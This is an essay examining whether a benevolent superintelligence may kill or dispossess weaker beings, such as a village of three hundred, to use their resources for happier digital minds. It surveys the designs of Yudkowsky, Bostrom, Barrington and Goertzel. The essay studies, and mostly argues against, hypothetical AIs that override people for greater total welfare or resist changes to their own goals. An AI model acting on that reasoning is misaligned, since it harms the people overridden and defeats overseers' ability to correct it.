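# Whether a Friendly AI may override weaker beings to put their resources to better use

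## What Friendly AI is, and what it would mean to override a weaker being

A Friendly AI is an artificial agent designed from the start to have benevolent goals. Writers usually picture it as far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the term, and the capital F marks his usage. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short early introduction, describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity. Yudkowsky's own designs tied benevolence more closely to what people choose for themselves. The article also rejects the picture, common in fiction, of a hostile machine held in check by safeguards, on the grounds that if the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, its makers have already failed.

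The words "on the whole" leave open whether a benevolent agent may take the land under a village, or even the matter in the villagers' bodies, if it would do far more good supporting other minds with better lives. Here, to override a being means to kill it, or to take resources it holds or needs, without its free consent and for the sake of a better use. The weaker beings are any that have moral claims but cannot resist the agent. They include humans, animals and less capable digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware and, for the sake of argument, have interests that matter morally).

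### An AI that does not care, and an AI that cares about everyone

Much of the worry about powerful AI concerns an agent that is indifferent to people. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, explain why indifference would be enough to threaten humans. Resources help with almost any goal, so a machine that wanted only to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would still want the resources people depend on. They quote Yudkowsky's line that such an AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". In a list of theses to which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied, Yudkowsky made the same point in economic terms, saying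 that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost for an AI that wants only paperclips.

A different danger is that an AI might take the same atoms because it cares about everyone. Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that yields the greatest sum of welfare over all beings, including those the act creates. An agent that acts on this view also has reason to consider whether the resources a being uses could produce more welfare elsewhere. According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a very powerful utilitarian AI could conclude that humans consume too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would be the most efficient way to increase pleasure. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that enforces whatever moral theory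 it is given. If given hedonistic utilitarianism, on which pleasure is the only good, the genie would harvest all available resources and fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith rewrites Yudkowsky's line about atoms, replacing the AI with utilitarianism.

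Muehlhauser and Helm would not call their genie benevolent. They offer it as a sign that nobody has yet found a moral theory that would produce a universe people want if it were enforced everywhere. On that reading, the genie is another machine with the wrong goals, fairly similar to the paperclip maker, and this is a fair objection to drawing too sharp a line between the two dangers. Still, many thoughtful people accept the utilitarian agent's reasons as moral, while nobody accepts the paperclip maker's. Some of those people may also influence what gets built. *Suicidal Compassion*, an AI Frontiers article hostile to utilitarianism, claims that most utilitarians working in frontier AI development hold the total version or find it the most convincing, though it grants that some would be reluctant to accept its most extreme conclusions.

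It might be very hard to tell from the outside whether a dangerous AI was benevolent or had the wrong goals. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that people should be extremely confident that they do not want an AI to kill millions of innocents, and much less confident that its designers got its goals right. So if the AI turns out to want to kill them, by far the likelier explanation is that its goals are wrong. That is a strong practical reason to stop any AI that proposes such a thing, but it does not settle the ethical question, which assumes that the AI is benevolent and has its facts right.

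### Why abundance does not remove the conflict

A human body, a farm and a star are all arrangements of matter and energy, and a capable enough agent could rearrange them. One might hope that a superintelligence able to make everybody rich would have no reason to want anyone's farm.

The hope looks mistaken for an agent that maximises a total. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) observes that once one artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware that runs it. The number of digital minds can therefore grow until the hardware runs out, and hardware takes matter and energy. However much the agent already has, it could use the farm's resources to run a few more minds. Whether those minds would gain more from the farm than the farmer does is a further question. The answer is always yes in Robert Nozick's imagined case of the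 "utility monster", a being that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it.

An agent with a more modest aim, such as a good life for everyone who now exists, could eventually have enough resources. So the conflict comes from the combination of finite resources and a goal that can always use more of them.

### Four acts that count as overriding

Suppose that three hundred people live in a village in a dry valley, and that a Friendly AI plans a computing plant nearby to run millions of happy digital minds. It could do any of these things:

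- kill the villagers and build where their houses stood;
- take what they need to live, by diverting the river that waters their only fields;
- take what they own beyond their needs, such as a wood that belongs to the village and that hardly anyone visits;
- claim what nobody yet owns, by building on an empty plateau above the valley.

Someone can consistently condemn the killings absolutely and have no complaint about the plateau. So "May a Friendly AI put resources to better use?" is a bad question until we know which resources are meant and what happens to whoever was relying on them.

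Taking the river is close to killing, because villagers with no water and nowhere to go will die, though more slowly. Barrington notes in a footnote that a simple ban on killing leaves a similar loophole, since it might give an AI an incentive to make people so miserable that they kill themselves. A ban that covered the houses but not the river would do little to protect the villagers. Taking the wood, by contrast, leaves everyone alive and fed. Governments routinely take surplus property through taxation, though the owners usually have some say.

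"Override" hardly describes building on the plateau, because nobody holds the plateau or needs it. The case is on the list because the same is true of the largest resources in the debate, the distant stars and galaxies. Carlsmith insists on keeping such cases apart from the rest. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and who come to control most of the future's resources through fair dealing alone. Everyone else keeps a private domain that is very large by present standards. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste to turn nearly everything else into paperclips. But he also thinks this is a quite different sort of wrong from killing people and taking their things, and closer to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land. A Friendly AI that claims the plateau is easier to defend than the sect, since by hypothesis it puts the land to the best possible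 use.

Carlsmith admits that the boundaries between the four acts are unclear. He asks when something becomes someone's, and whether wild animals have rights to their territory. If goats live on the plateau, or if the villagers' grandchildren would have needed it, the AI may be taking something from them after all.

Different moral views classify the four acts differently. A total utilitarian sees no difference in kind among them. On this view, the AI should estimate total welfare under each plan and choose the plan with the most. Killing differs from taking the wood only in that it does more harm and so needs a larger gain to justify it. Such an AI would presumably start with the plateau, where building would harm nobody, and turn to the village only once the plateau was full.

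A side constraint is a limit on what an agent may do to a being, and it holds even when breaking it would produce more good. Someone who accepts only a constraint against killing will protect the houses, and must then decide whether taking the river also counts as killing. Someone who adds a constraint against theft will protect the wood as well. Neither would object to taking the plateau unless something lives there.

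On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so creating a happy being is not in itself a gain. If the plant would bring the digital minds into existence, their happiness does not offset the villagers' loss. If the minds already exist and are short of power, they too stand to lose something, and a person-affecting view alone gives the village no special protection. The view can therefore defend humans only against digital minds that do not yet exist, though people sometimes use it as a defence against digital minds in general.

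A being has moral status if its interests count in their own right, and on some views its status also determines how much they count. Someone who thinks the digital minds have a higher status than the villagers will give an interest more weight when a digital mind has it than when a villager does. If goats have moral status, their interests also count in deciding how to use the plateau.

### What is best, what is permitted and what is required

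Building the plant in place of the village could be wrong even if everyone agreed that the result would be a better world. An outcome is best when no other available outcome contains more of what matters. An act is permissible when the agent does no wrong by doing it, and required when the agent would do wrong by not doing it. Under total utilitarianism, apart from ties, the act with the best outcome is the only permissible one and is therefore required. Most other views distinguish between what is best, what is permissible and what is required. A side constraint, for example, can forbid the act with the best outcome. Many people would also say that the AI may build on the plateau but would do nothing wrong by leaving it empty.

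The claim that "a Friendly AI should override the villagers" is ambiguous. Its strongest reading is that an AI would be acting wrongly if it spared the village.

Barrington gives the clearest case of an agent that distinguishes what is best from what is permissible. Suppose the same resources could make one hundred humans happy or make one million other beings ten times happier. On a simple sum, the second use yields a hundred thousand times as much welfare. Designers could try to protect the humans by training the AI to believe that some group of humans is worth more than any number of the other beings. Barrington thinks this belief is false, and that a capable reasoner would either discover this or, if its designers had made the belief unshakeable, draw further false conclusions from it. It might decide that human DNA is what makes humans valuable, and replace them with creatures that have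 human DNA but no feelings. Someone who thinks the belief is true will not share this worry. Barrington's alternative is an AI that accepts that the second use would produce more welfare, but leaves the humans alone because it has a duty not to kill them.

In Barrington's account, such an agent gives each act two scores, one for its expected breach of duty and one for its expected value. It compares acts by the duty score first and uses value only to break ties. Taken literally, this rule would paralyse the agent, since almost any act carries some small risk of killing somebody. Barrington therefore rounds the expected breach before comparing. In the village example, if each death counts as one unit and scores are rounded to the nearest hundredth, a plant design with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one villager scores zero, so value decides. Clearing the village with its people inside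 scores three hundred, and no amount of happiness in the plant can make that preferable to a safe alternative. Because he rounds the expected harm and not the probability, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people still counts as one death.

What people should build can differ from what a benevolent agent ought to do. Barrington says that a small number of engineers have no right to create technology directed at destroying the lives of people around the world, whatever the total benefits and harms. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes the designers' position if hedonistic utilitarianism were the objectively true morality. If a superintelligence would follow the true morality whatever its designers intended, building one would doom humanity. If the designers could choose its values, they would have to choose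 between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

### Bostrom's early case for designing benevolence in

Bostrom's 2003 essay is an early argument that designers do have this choice and must not neglect it. He grants that a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could also be better than humans at ethics, to the extent that ethical questions have answers that reasoning can reach. People could even ask it how they themselves would judge an outcome after very long reflection. But a superintelligence that reasons well about ethics may not want to act on its conclusions. Bostrom gives the example of one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Designers choose a superintelligence's initial motives,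 and he concludes that they should make friendliness its top goal.

He then argues that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. An agent judges its options, including changing its own goals, by the goals it has now. If it wants X and sees that coming to want Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. Bostrom compares a friendly superintelligence to a true friend, who wants to keep caring about you. He limits the argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have, and takes this as a reason to build a superintelligence that has one.

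Bostrom warned that designers might serve only themselves or whoever commissioned the work. Even a well-meaning team could produce a false utopia, a world that looks desirable now but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. He wanted every human to receive a substantial part of the benefits, and thought that many sentient animals probably should too. If the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny part would be enough for a very long and very good life. He left open how the AI should divide its goodwill between different people and nonhuman creatures.

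His argument about stability makes that gap matter more. An agent whose top goal is the greatest total welfare will hold on to that goal just as firmly as one whose top goal is the welfare of everyone now alive. Designers could reasonably call either goal philanthropic, but only the second gives an agent a standing reason to leave the three hundred villagers where they are.

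## What Yudkowsky's designs for Friendly AI would protect

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) started from what people choose for themselves, rather than making the greatest total welfare the AI's goal. Three years later he replaced this account with one that also starts from human choices but gives the villagers a less certain defence.

### Consent as the interim rule

In the 2001 design, Yudkowsky assumes what he calls volition-based Friendliness. The AI must not cause pain, death or alteration without the consent of whoever suffers it, and it should try to intervene when it sees this happening. It should also try to fulfil sentient beings' requests, as long as that hurts nobody else. In his glossary, he adds that a Friendly AI does not violate anyone's "personal environment".

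The rule is about consent, not welfare. Yudkowsky suggests that death may be wrong only insofar as somebody does not want to die. He asks whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's explicit and informed request. An absolute ban on killing would stop the doctor, but the volitional rule presumably would not. The volitional rule would still stop an AI from killing three hundred villagers who want to live, no matter how many happy minds could use the valley. It would also stop the AI from diverting the river, and it probably protects the wood too, if a village's wood belongs to its personal environment.

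The happiness of the digital minds does not change this. Those that do not yet exist have made no requests, and while existing ones may ask for more power, the AI may not hurt anyone to supply it.

Yudkowsky meant the rule to be provisional, though. He calls fulfilling requests and relieving involuntary pain "interim results", which keep the AI Friendly while it works towards something better founded. He thought moral decisions might well turn out to depend on volition alone, but added that nobody can be that sure about ethics.

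This is why his AI differs from the one in Bostrom's argument about stability, which protects its top goal from change. Yudkowsky worried that an AI whose goals are correct by definition has a motive to resist any correction, so in his design the AI can be mistaken about what Friendliness is. When a programmer types that some action was unFriendly, the AI treats the sentence as evidence about Friendliness, much as it would treat a thermometer reading as evidence about the temperature. This lets the AI repair a bad rule that its programmers gave it, but it could also revise the rule that protects the village.

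The design does allow for rules that the AI never breaks, which Yudkowsky calls ethical injunctions. He justifies them by the risk of error, because when breaking a rule seems fully justified, the AI is more likely to be mistaken than right. This argument is close to Barrington's reason for distrusting an AI that wants to kill innocents, and it seems to weaken as the AI becomes more reliable.

### What remains when selfish wishes cancel

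Yudkowsky divides the human mind into three layers to find the final content of Friendliness. The bottom layer consists of the evolved mechanisms that practically all humans share. The middle layer consists of quantities that vary between people along a bell curve, such as the strength of an ability or an emotion. The top layer is personality, including beliefs and ideas. Yudkowsky argues that the AI's final values should rest on the lower two layers, so that they do not depend on the personality of whoever programmed it.

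The AI would then overlay the shared preferences of all humans and find where they accumulate. Selfish preferences mostly cancel because each favours a different person, while altruistic preferences add up because they favour the same outcomes. Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between ordinary light and a laser. If each of six billion people would like to own the Solar System but would also accept equal division as fair, then every plan with a single owner has one supporter, and equal division has six billion.

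Yudkowsky illustrates the result with two children arguing over a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should split it evenly. A compromise between their demands would give the boy three-quarters, but Yudkowsky says the fair division is still half each. If 95 per cent of humanity agrees that an equal split is fair, it makes no difference that the other 5 per cent each think it fairer to get the whole Solar System. People might settle other matters by compromise, but a majority decides what is fair at this lowest level.

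The example shows how the method deals with greed, which is the easier problem. The boy gives no reason for wanting the whole bar, and as far as we know both children would enjoy it equally. An AI that wants the valley for millions of happy minds has an impartial reason. The cancelling may even count against the villagers, because each villager's wish to keep their own house favours that villager, and such preferences weaken when the AI overlays everyone's. A general wish, common to most of humanity, that nobody should lose their home against their will could survive. Most people probably do have that wish, but it would protect the village only if it were stronger than whatever altruism people would feel towards the minds in the plant.

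Yudkowsky's minimum standard for the final content is that it must converge at least as far as ordinary human intuitions do. His example is that probably at least 95 per cent of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The figure is his guess, though it is probably not too high. The case is easy because a proof is worth very little if nobody is left to read it. The example therefore separates a Friendly AI from an indifferent one, but it doesn't test a benevolent reason for override. A broader version in his question-and-answer section relies on 95 per cent of people thinking it bad for an AI to wipe out the human species, whatever the reason. That version still concerns the whole species, so it doesn't cover the village of three hundred people.

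He also requires that any remaining disagreement matter very little to each individual compared with what all humans gain. This requirement applies only to questions on which human values fail to converge, so it does not guarantee that nobody will come out badly. If human values converged on clearing the valley, the villagers could not appeal to this requirement.

### The Sysop and everyone's share

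The most concrete account of what people would keep is the Sysop Scenario, though Yudkowsky regards it as a side issue. A Sysop is a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Yudkowsky places it between a wish-granting genie and a law of physics: killing, harming or altering another person without explicit permission would be as impossible as violating the conservation of momentum. The Sysop would also not let anyone use more than their share of the Solar System, and it would not upload anyone (move their mind onto a computer) against their will.

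In Yudkowsky's scenario, everyone alive could upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System (there were then about six billion people), stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it. He says that a superintelligent Friendly AI would not care how much money anyone had, so the scenario replaces present holdings with equal ones.

Yudkowsky calls people who choose to remain ordinary humans with twentieth-century technology "pedestrians". Pedestrians are slow, he says, but they still have rights, and you can't just run them over. He thinks it would be fair to leave them the Earth if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as the Earth does of the Solar System's mass. That fraction is about three parts in a million, so roughly eighteen thousand people would be enough.

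Minds might be so easy to copy, Yudkowsky notes in a footnote, that humanity could be poor within seconds if the Sysop redivided the Solar System every time somebody created a new one. He tentatively suggests dividing the available mass once, among the humans alive at the time, and tracking property rights from then on. Anybody who wanted to create a new citizen would first have to hand over a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power for it to live on.

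Under that rule, anyone who wants to run millions of happy minds has to use their own share of resources to do it. The villagers keep theirs, even if the minds would make far better use of it, because the scenario does not allocate resources by who would gain the most from them. A total utilitarian would see this as waste on an astronomical scale.

Owners could not do whatever they liked with their shares. One reason to have a Sysop is the danger of what Yudkowsky calls a hell polis, a community behind unbreakable defences whose rulers create and torture trillions of sentient victims. The Sysop would intervene to prevent this, and would even stop somebody on Earth from using a home computer to build an AI that they could torment. The scenario protects digital minds from cruelty but gives them no claim to anyone else's matter.

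Nobody could opt out of the Sysop itself. Yudkowsky considers people who simply hate the idea, and says that separate civilisations would be the right answer if these people's frustration would outweigh that of the people in hell polises. He thus weighs harms where an objector might claim a right to be left alone. He also states that the Sysop is a means and not a moral principle. Its desirability depends on its predicted results, and a Friendly AI that predicted different results would do something else.

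The 2001 design therefore forbids override while the interim rule is in force, and a Sysop would make it physically impossible. The ban survives only if the values humans share support it, and Yudkowsky clearly expected that they would.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had become more cautious by the time of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a Friendly AI should begin by carrying out the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. He distinguishes a person's volition from their decision. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

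Besides adding knowledge to its model of each person, the AI would work out what people would want if they thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The wish to be a better person matters a good deal. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The condition about growing up together means that the AI should model people living and arguing with one another, rather than extrapolate what each would become alone in a padded cell.

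To decide whether to clear the village, the AI has to predict what people would want after learning all the facts, including what life is like for the digital minds, and after a good deal of moral growth. Knowing what most people would say today is not enough. Anyone who thinks that people become total utilitarians if they reflect for long enough should expect CEV to clear the valley. Yudkowsky said that CEV would reach the conclusion of any moral argument so compelling that everyone with an open mind must accept it, but he doubted that such an argument exists.

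The AI acts only where people's extrapolated volitions cohere, which requires strong agreement between many of them and no strong disagreement. A volition counts for less if the AI can't predict it (which Yudkowsky calls spread), if it contradicts itself (muddle), or if it is so far from the person's present views that it would be hard to explain to them. A strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might therefore defeat a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent.

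He also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about. That should help the villagers, because clearing a particular valley is a specific positive act and would need wide agreement. But their own objections would count for little, since three hundred people are one in twenty million of humanity. They would need many other people to object on their behalf.

Even this protection is provisional, because later in the same paper Yudkowsky decided that his rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the AI's starting procedure. They could make a bad start too hard to correct, so a strong enough agreement might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure.

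### Why CEV contains no list of rights

Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, meaning a procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would want to replace it. The replacement could be a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or nothing. He chose not to fix any rights in advance, for several reasons.

One was that the programmers would probably get them wrong. He points out that until recently people accepted practices that now seem barbaric, and he expects later generations to say the same of ours. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be mistaken. He complains that other proposals for AI morality consist of a few great principles, with no way to escape them if they are bad.

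Yudkowsky also wanted his design to be fair. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build the first superintelligence and are afraid of making a mistake. The rest of us would want them to extrapolate from what everyone wants, rather than write in the principles they are surest of, and he thinks he should follow the same advice himself.

Yudkowsky also wanted to start with a collective procedure because it could still decide to give every individual a protected domain. If the programmers began with protected domains, he argues, nobody could later revise the rules for how those domains interact, and any error would be permanent.

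Christian Rovner, whose questions appear in the paper, worried that the majority could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can find an inalienable right only in the minds of people who believe in it. If most of extrapolated humanity did not share that belief, he argued, building the right into the AI would amount to taking over the world.

This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that somebody has to decide what goes into the AI and that programmers have no special authority to do so, but not that the right is unreal. Someone who thinks rights are fixed limits will say that a villager's claim not to be killed never depended on anyone's agreement. Yudkowsky admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest nonconsensual touch, but he was no longer sure. He guessed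 that CEV's successor would contain a Bill of Rights, perhaps one that binds all later systems forever.

### Outcomes that may horrify us, and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky warns that something about the future is guaranteed to horrify people alive today, because things will get better. He says most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks we might be shocked, for example, if humanity abandoned private property or if everyone ended up on a computer "whether they like it or not".

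He offers both as examples of what a good future might contain, not as predictions, and both could involve overriding someone. In 2001, he had listed uploading someone against their will as a request that a Sysop would refuse.

He also describes a real possibility that he would find plainly bad. Even after extrapolation, only 20 per cent of people might care about being nice, and the other 80 per cent might agree that anyone with computing power may do anything they want with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. CEV would then permit the hell polis that the Sysop was meant to prevent.

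As a safeguard, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, somebody tolerant and broad-minded who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky was not sure whether a finished theory of Friendly AI would require one. The programmers could also refuse to go ahead, but they could not adjust the result to their liking. He regards doing so as another way of taking over the world. If the first attempt failed, he would let them try about two other reasonable definitions of what humanity wants.

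Horror would be a poor guide to which futures the Last Judge should reject if good futures are horrifying too, and Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future at all. The Judge can also only approve or reject the predicted future as a whole. If that future is wonderful except that the AI clears one valley of its people, the Judge must either accept the clearance or give up everything else. A Last Judge might therefore prevent a general catastrophe, but would do little to protect a small group whom nearly everybody else would be content to override.

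### Animals and digital minds

CEV starts from the humans alive when the AI begins. In Yudkowsky's design, whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees would depend on the majority of those humans' extrapolated volitions. His only other remark about animals is that later generations may see keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime.

One objection is that goats and digital minds have interests of their own, yet the AI would protect them only if humans would want it to. If starving a goat is wrong because of what happens to the goat, its protection should not depend on human approval. Humans also have a conflict of interest, since they would be judging their own claims to land and energy against those of beings with no vote. Yudkowsky worries that 80 per cent of humanity might rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20 per cent, but his starting point excludes every nonhuman. The AI researcher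 Ben Goertzel proposed principles that do not put humans at the centre in this way.

Yudkowsky does not answer this objection directly, but two of his points bear on it. He says that somebody has to decide what counts as an individual, and that if the programmers decide this permanently, they have to get it right on the first attempt. He also doubts that extrapolating a mind always helps it. A six-month-old infant does not have the goal of becoming an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own volition might turn it into something very capable and very strange. The problem is presumably worse for a goat, because it is hard to say what a goat would want if it knew more and thought faster, or whether it would still be a goat.

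This is a good argument against giving goats a vote, but a weaker one against protecting them, because an AI could take account of a goat's hunger without extrapolating the goat's opinions. Starting with humans can also rule out later options. If extrapolated humanity decides against the goats in the first round, the goats will have no vote in the second.

His better reply answers people who fear that humans are too nasty for CEV to work. Yudkowsky says that when somebody imagines a bad outcome and recoils from it, the judgement that makes them recoil is part of what the AI extrapolates. CEV would therefore take into account the concern of anyone appalled by an AI that ignores animals. If people come to care more about animals as they learn more and become kinder, CEV might protect animals far better than present laws do, but that prediction about humans could be wrong.

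CEV therefore does not forbid override. The AI would spare the village if humanity's extrapolated volition favoured sparing it, but would clear it if humanity coherently wanted that. The villagers at least have a say, and everyone else who has one is also human. The goats, and any digital minds that might replace the villagers, have no say unless humans choose to give them one.

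## Goertzel's principles of joy, growth and choice

Under CEV, the villagers' fate depends on what humanity would want on reflection. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, preferred to start from abstract values that do not mention humans. He wanted principles general enough to guide whatever minds exist after a Transcension, his term for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology. He also asked what should happen if superhuman AIs found that the mass-energy in human bodies would do more good in some other form.

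Goertzel does not claim to prove these principles. He thinks reason can show which rules serve a principle, but the choice of a first principle has to rest on something else. He therefore sets out several candidates and compares what each would lead to.

### Happiness alone, and happiness with growth

Cosmic Hedonism aims at the greatest total happiness in the cosmos. It closely resembles the theory that Muehlhauser and Helm gave to their genie, and Goertzel sees a similar problem with it. By its standard, the best universe might be one unbroken wave of pleasure, which he calls the "universal orgasm", with no minds, life or humanity left in any form we know.

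His first repair, the Principle of Joyous Growth, tells the agent to maximise both happiness and growth. Growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe, so an unchanging state of bliss is no longer enough. An agent often cannot maximise two quantities at once, so in practice it would maximise a weighted average of them, and different weights would produce quite different worlds.

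This repair barely helps the villagers. Their language and songs are patterns too, so clearing the valley would sacrifice some growth, but a plant full of inventive digital minds could produce far more complicated patterns, and the AI could keep a recording of the songs. Goertzel himself calls the principle "definitively un-Friendly" in Yudkowsky's sense, because humans are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". He also says it is consistent with painlessly annihilating minds that are unhappy or not productive enough and replacing them with better ones.

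### What choice adds

Goertzel favours a principle he calls Voluntary Joyous Growth, under which an agent should maximise happiness, growth and choice. Sentient beings should be able to choose their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. He thinks this leads to a moderate compassion. An agent that values choice has a reason not to dissolve an unhappy mind, so it will tend to help that mind grow and enjoy itself instead.

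He then applies the principle to the mass-energy in humans. Even if superhuman AIs determine that joy and growth would be greatest with that mass-energy in another use, he says, each human's choice about whether to remain human will still be "respected and figured into the equation". The two parts of that phrase are in tension. An AI that respected a refusal as a doctor respects a patient's refusal of surgery would let the person remain human, but if the refusal is one term in an equation, other terms can outweigh it.

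Most of the essay supports the second reading. Goertzel says that free choice for all beings could not be an absolute commandment, because their wills conflict too often. When they conflict, he says, the agent should side with the being whose choice will lead to greater universal happiness and growth.

That rule could cancel the protection entirely. Suppose a villager wants to stay alive, an AI wants to use the villager's matter, and the AI's plan would yield more joy and growth. If the AI counts as one of the parties, the rule favors it in every such case. A defender could answer that an AI acting on the principle is more like a judge, whose own wishes don't count, so there is no conflict until somebody else wants the matter. This is a fair answer, but it would not protect the villager for long in a region where millions of digital minds want more hardware.

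Philip Sutton, who reviewed an earlier draft, pointed out that Goertzel had left out the value of preserving what already exists. Goertzel named this value Nostalgia and admitted that it did not matter much to him, although he thought people should have the choice to keep the things they care about. An agent can usually preserve the patterns that people care about and build new ones with the rest of the universe. But if the universe were "full", with every piece of mass-energy belonging to a pattern that some sentient being cherishes, Goertzel would favour growth over preservation.

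Goertzel doubts that the universe will ever be full, since growth may keep opening new horizons. This is less reassuring when the agent is trying to maximise growth, because it is working to fill whatever space there is. The passage suggests that a wood the villagers love would be at risk once the empty land had run out. It does not show that Goertzel would allow an agent to take a villager's body, because it sets growth against attachment, not against choice.

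### The price of a refusal

Goertzel gives no formula and no weights. The following sum is an added illustration, not his, and its numbers are invented. Let an agent score each possible outcome by

V = aJ + bG + cC

where J, G and C are the amounts of joy, growth and choice, and a, b and c say how much a unit of each counts. Set a at 1, and leave growth out by supposing that it is the same either way. One human yields 1 unit of joy. A replacement made from the same matter would yield 100. Honouring the human's refusal counts as 1 unit of choice.

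Sparing the human then scores 1 + c, and overriding scores 100. Sparing wins only if c exceeds 99, and the two tie at exactly 99. A cautious designer might set c at 1,000, but overriding would still win if the replacement yielded 2,000 units of joy. For a replacement that yields r units, c must exceed r − 1, so no finite weight protects the human against every possible replacement. In the valley, if all three hundred villagers refuse and the plant would run three million minds at 1 unit of joy each, the villagers are safe only if c exceeds 9,999.

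These figures favour the villagers because they give the new minds no choices of their own. A principle of *maximising* choice would presumably count those too. If the replacement also gains 1 unit of choice by living as it wants, override scores 100 + c against 1 + c, and the weight on choice no longer affects the comparison. If the same matter would support ten such minds, override scores 1,000 + 10c, and raising c strengthens the case for override. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the agent should respect the choices of beings who already exist or bring about as much choosing as it can. Goertzel's argument about compassion requires the first reading, but his wording fits the second at least as well.

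One unit may seem an absurdly low value for a refusal to die. The designer could instead weight each choice by what is at stake, so that refusing death counts for thousands of units and refusing to have a wood disturbed counts for one. This sensible improvement would prevent many overrides that a cruder sum would allow. But the villager's life would still have a finite value, and if the total benefit of overriding the villager can grow without limit, it will eventually reach that value.

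### Putting choice first

An agent could instead let minds have their choices wherever possible and consider joy and growth only when those choices conflict. Goertzel calls this principle Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism. He developed it from a suggestion Rafal Smigrodzki made on an email list about the future of AI. Smigrodzki proposed a rule for choosing ethical rules: "Find rules that will be accepted." Goertzel points out that rules can only be accepted if there are minds able to accept or reject them.

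In the illustration, a human who refuses is now safe whether the replacement would yield 100 units of joy or a billion. The structure resembles Barrington's, but with choice in place of duty. Minds that do not yet exist cannot create a conflict because they have made no choices, so the villagers keep their valley if the plant is only a possibility.

The villagers are much less safe once the minds exist. Suppose the AI builds a small plant on the plateau, and the minds inside come to want the power that the river could supply. The AI cannot give both sides what they want, so it decides by joy and growth, and the villagers lose just as they did under the sum. An AI that cared about joy and growth could even create the minds to produce the conflict. Yudkowsky's tentative rule that anyone who makes a new citizen must provide for it would block this, but it is a rule about property, and Goertzel's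 principle contains nothing like it.

The principle of choice also does not distinguish between wanting to be left alone and wanting somebody else's river. Both are choices, so anyone who thinks the first should win must give some other reason.

Goertzel objects to the principle for a different reason. He imagines that every mind in the universe decides to play video games in a private simulated world. Their choices never conflict, so joy and growth never get considered, and the minds may go on making themselves unhappy and refusing to develop forever. He therefore prefers Voluntary Joyous Growth, which is more flexible. But the flexibility that would let an AI disturb the players for the sake of joy and growth would also let it overrule the villagers for the same reason. It is hard to allow one without the other unless harm to the chooser counts differently from benefit to strangers, and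 his three quantities do not make that distinction.

Human Preservationism ranks the survival of the human race above everything else, including choice. It holds that the AI should not let humans become something else, even if all of them wanted to. Goertzel knew of no serious transhumanist who held this view, though he found it consistent. It offers little protection to a village of three hundred people, since humanity can survive their loss.

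Goertzel found a milder version, Cautious Developmentalism, somewhat more appealing. It would keep human life roughly as it is and allow only slow, careful research into anything more radical. An AI he called a Singularity Steward would watch for dangerous projects and move towards a Transcension only if the vast majority of humans agreed. He disliked the surveillance but thought this might be the best option if nobody could soon work out what repeated self-improvement does to an AI. He also thought the Steward would be easier to design because it is meant to stay as it is.

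### Whether concern for humans would last

Goertzel's second reason for leaving humans out of the basic principle concerns AIs that keep rewriting themselves. In reply to Yudkowsky's first design, Goertzel (2002) argued that such an AI would probably lose a top-level goal of being good to humans. He thinks minds tend to put abstract concepts at the top, where they control the more specific ones below, an arrangement he calls part of a "dual network". "Be good to humans" is a specific value, so if designers put it at the top, he expects self-modification to overturn this arrangement before long. He thinks designers would do better to start with something more general, such as valuing life, and teach the AI kindness to humans as one application.

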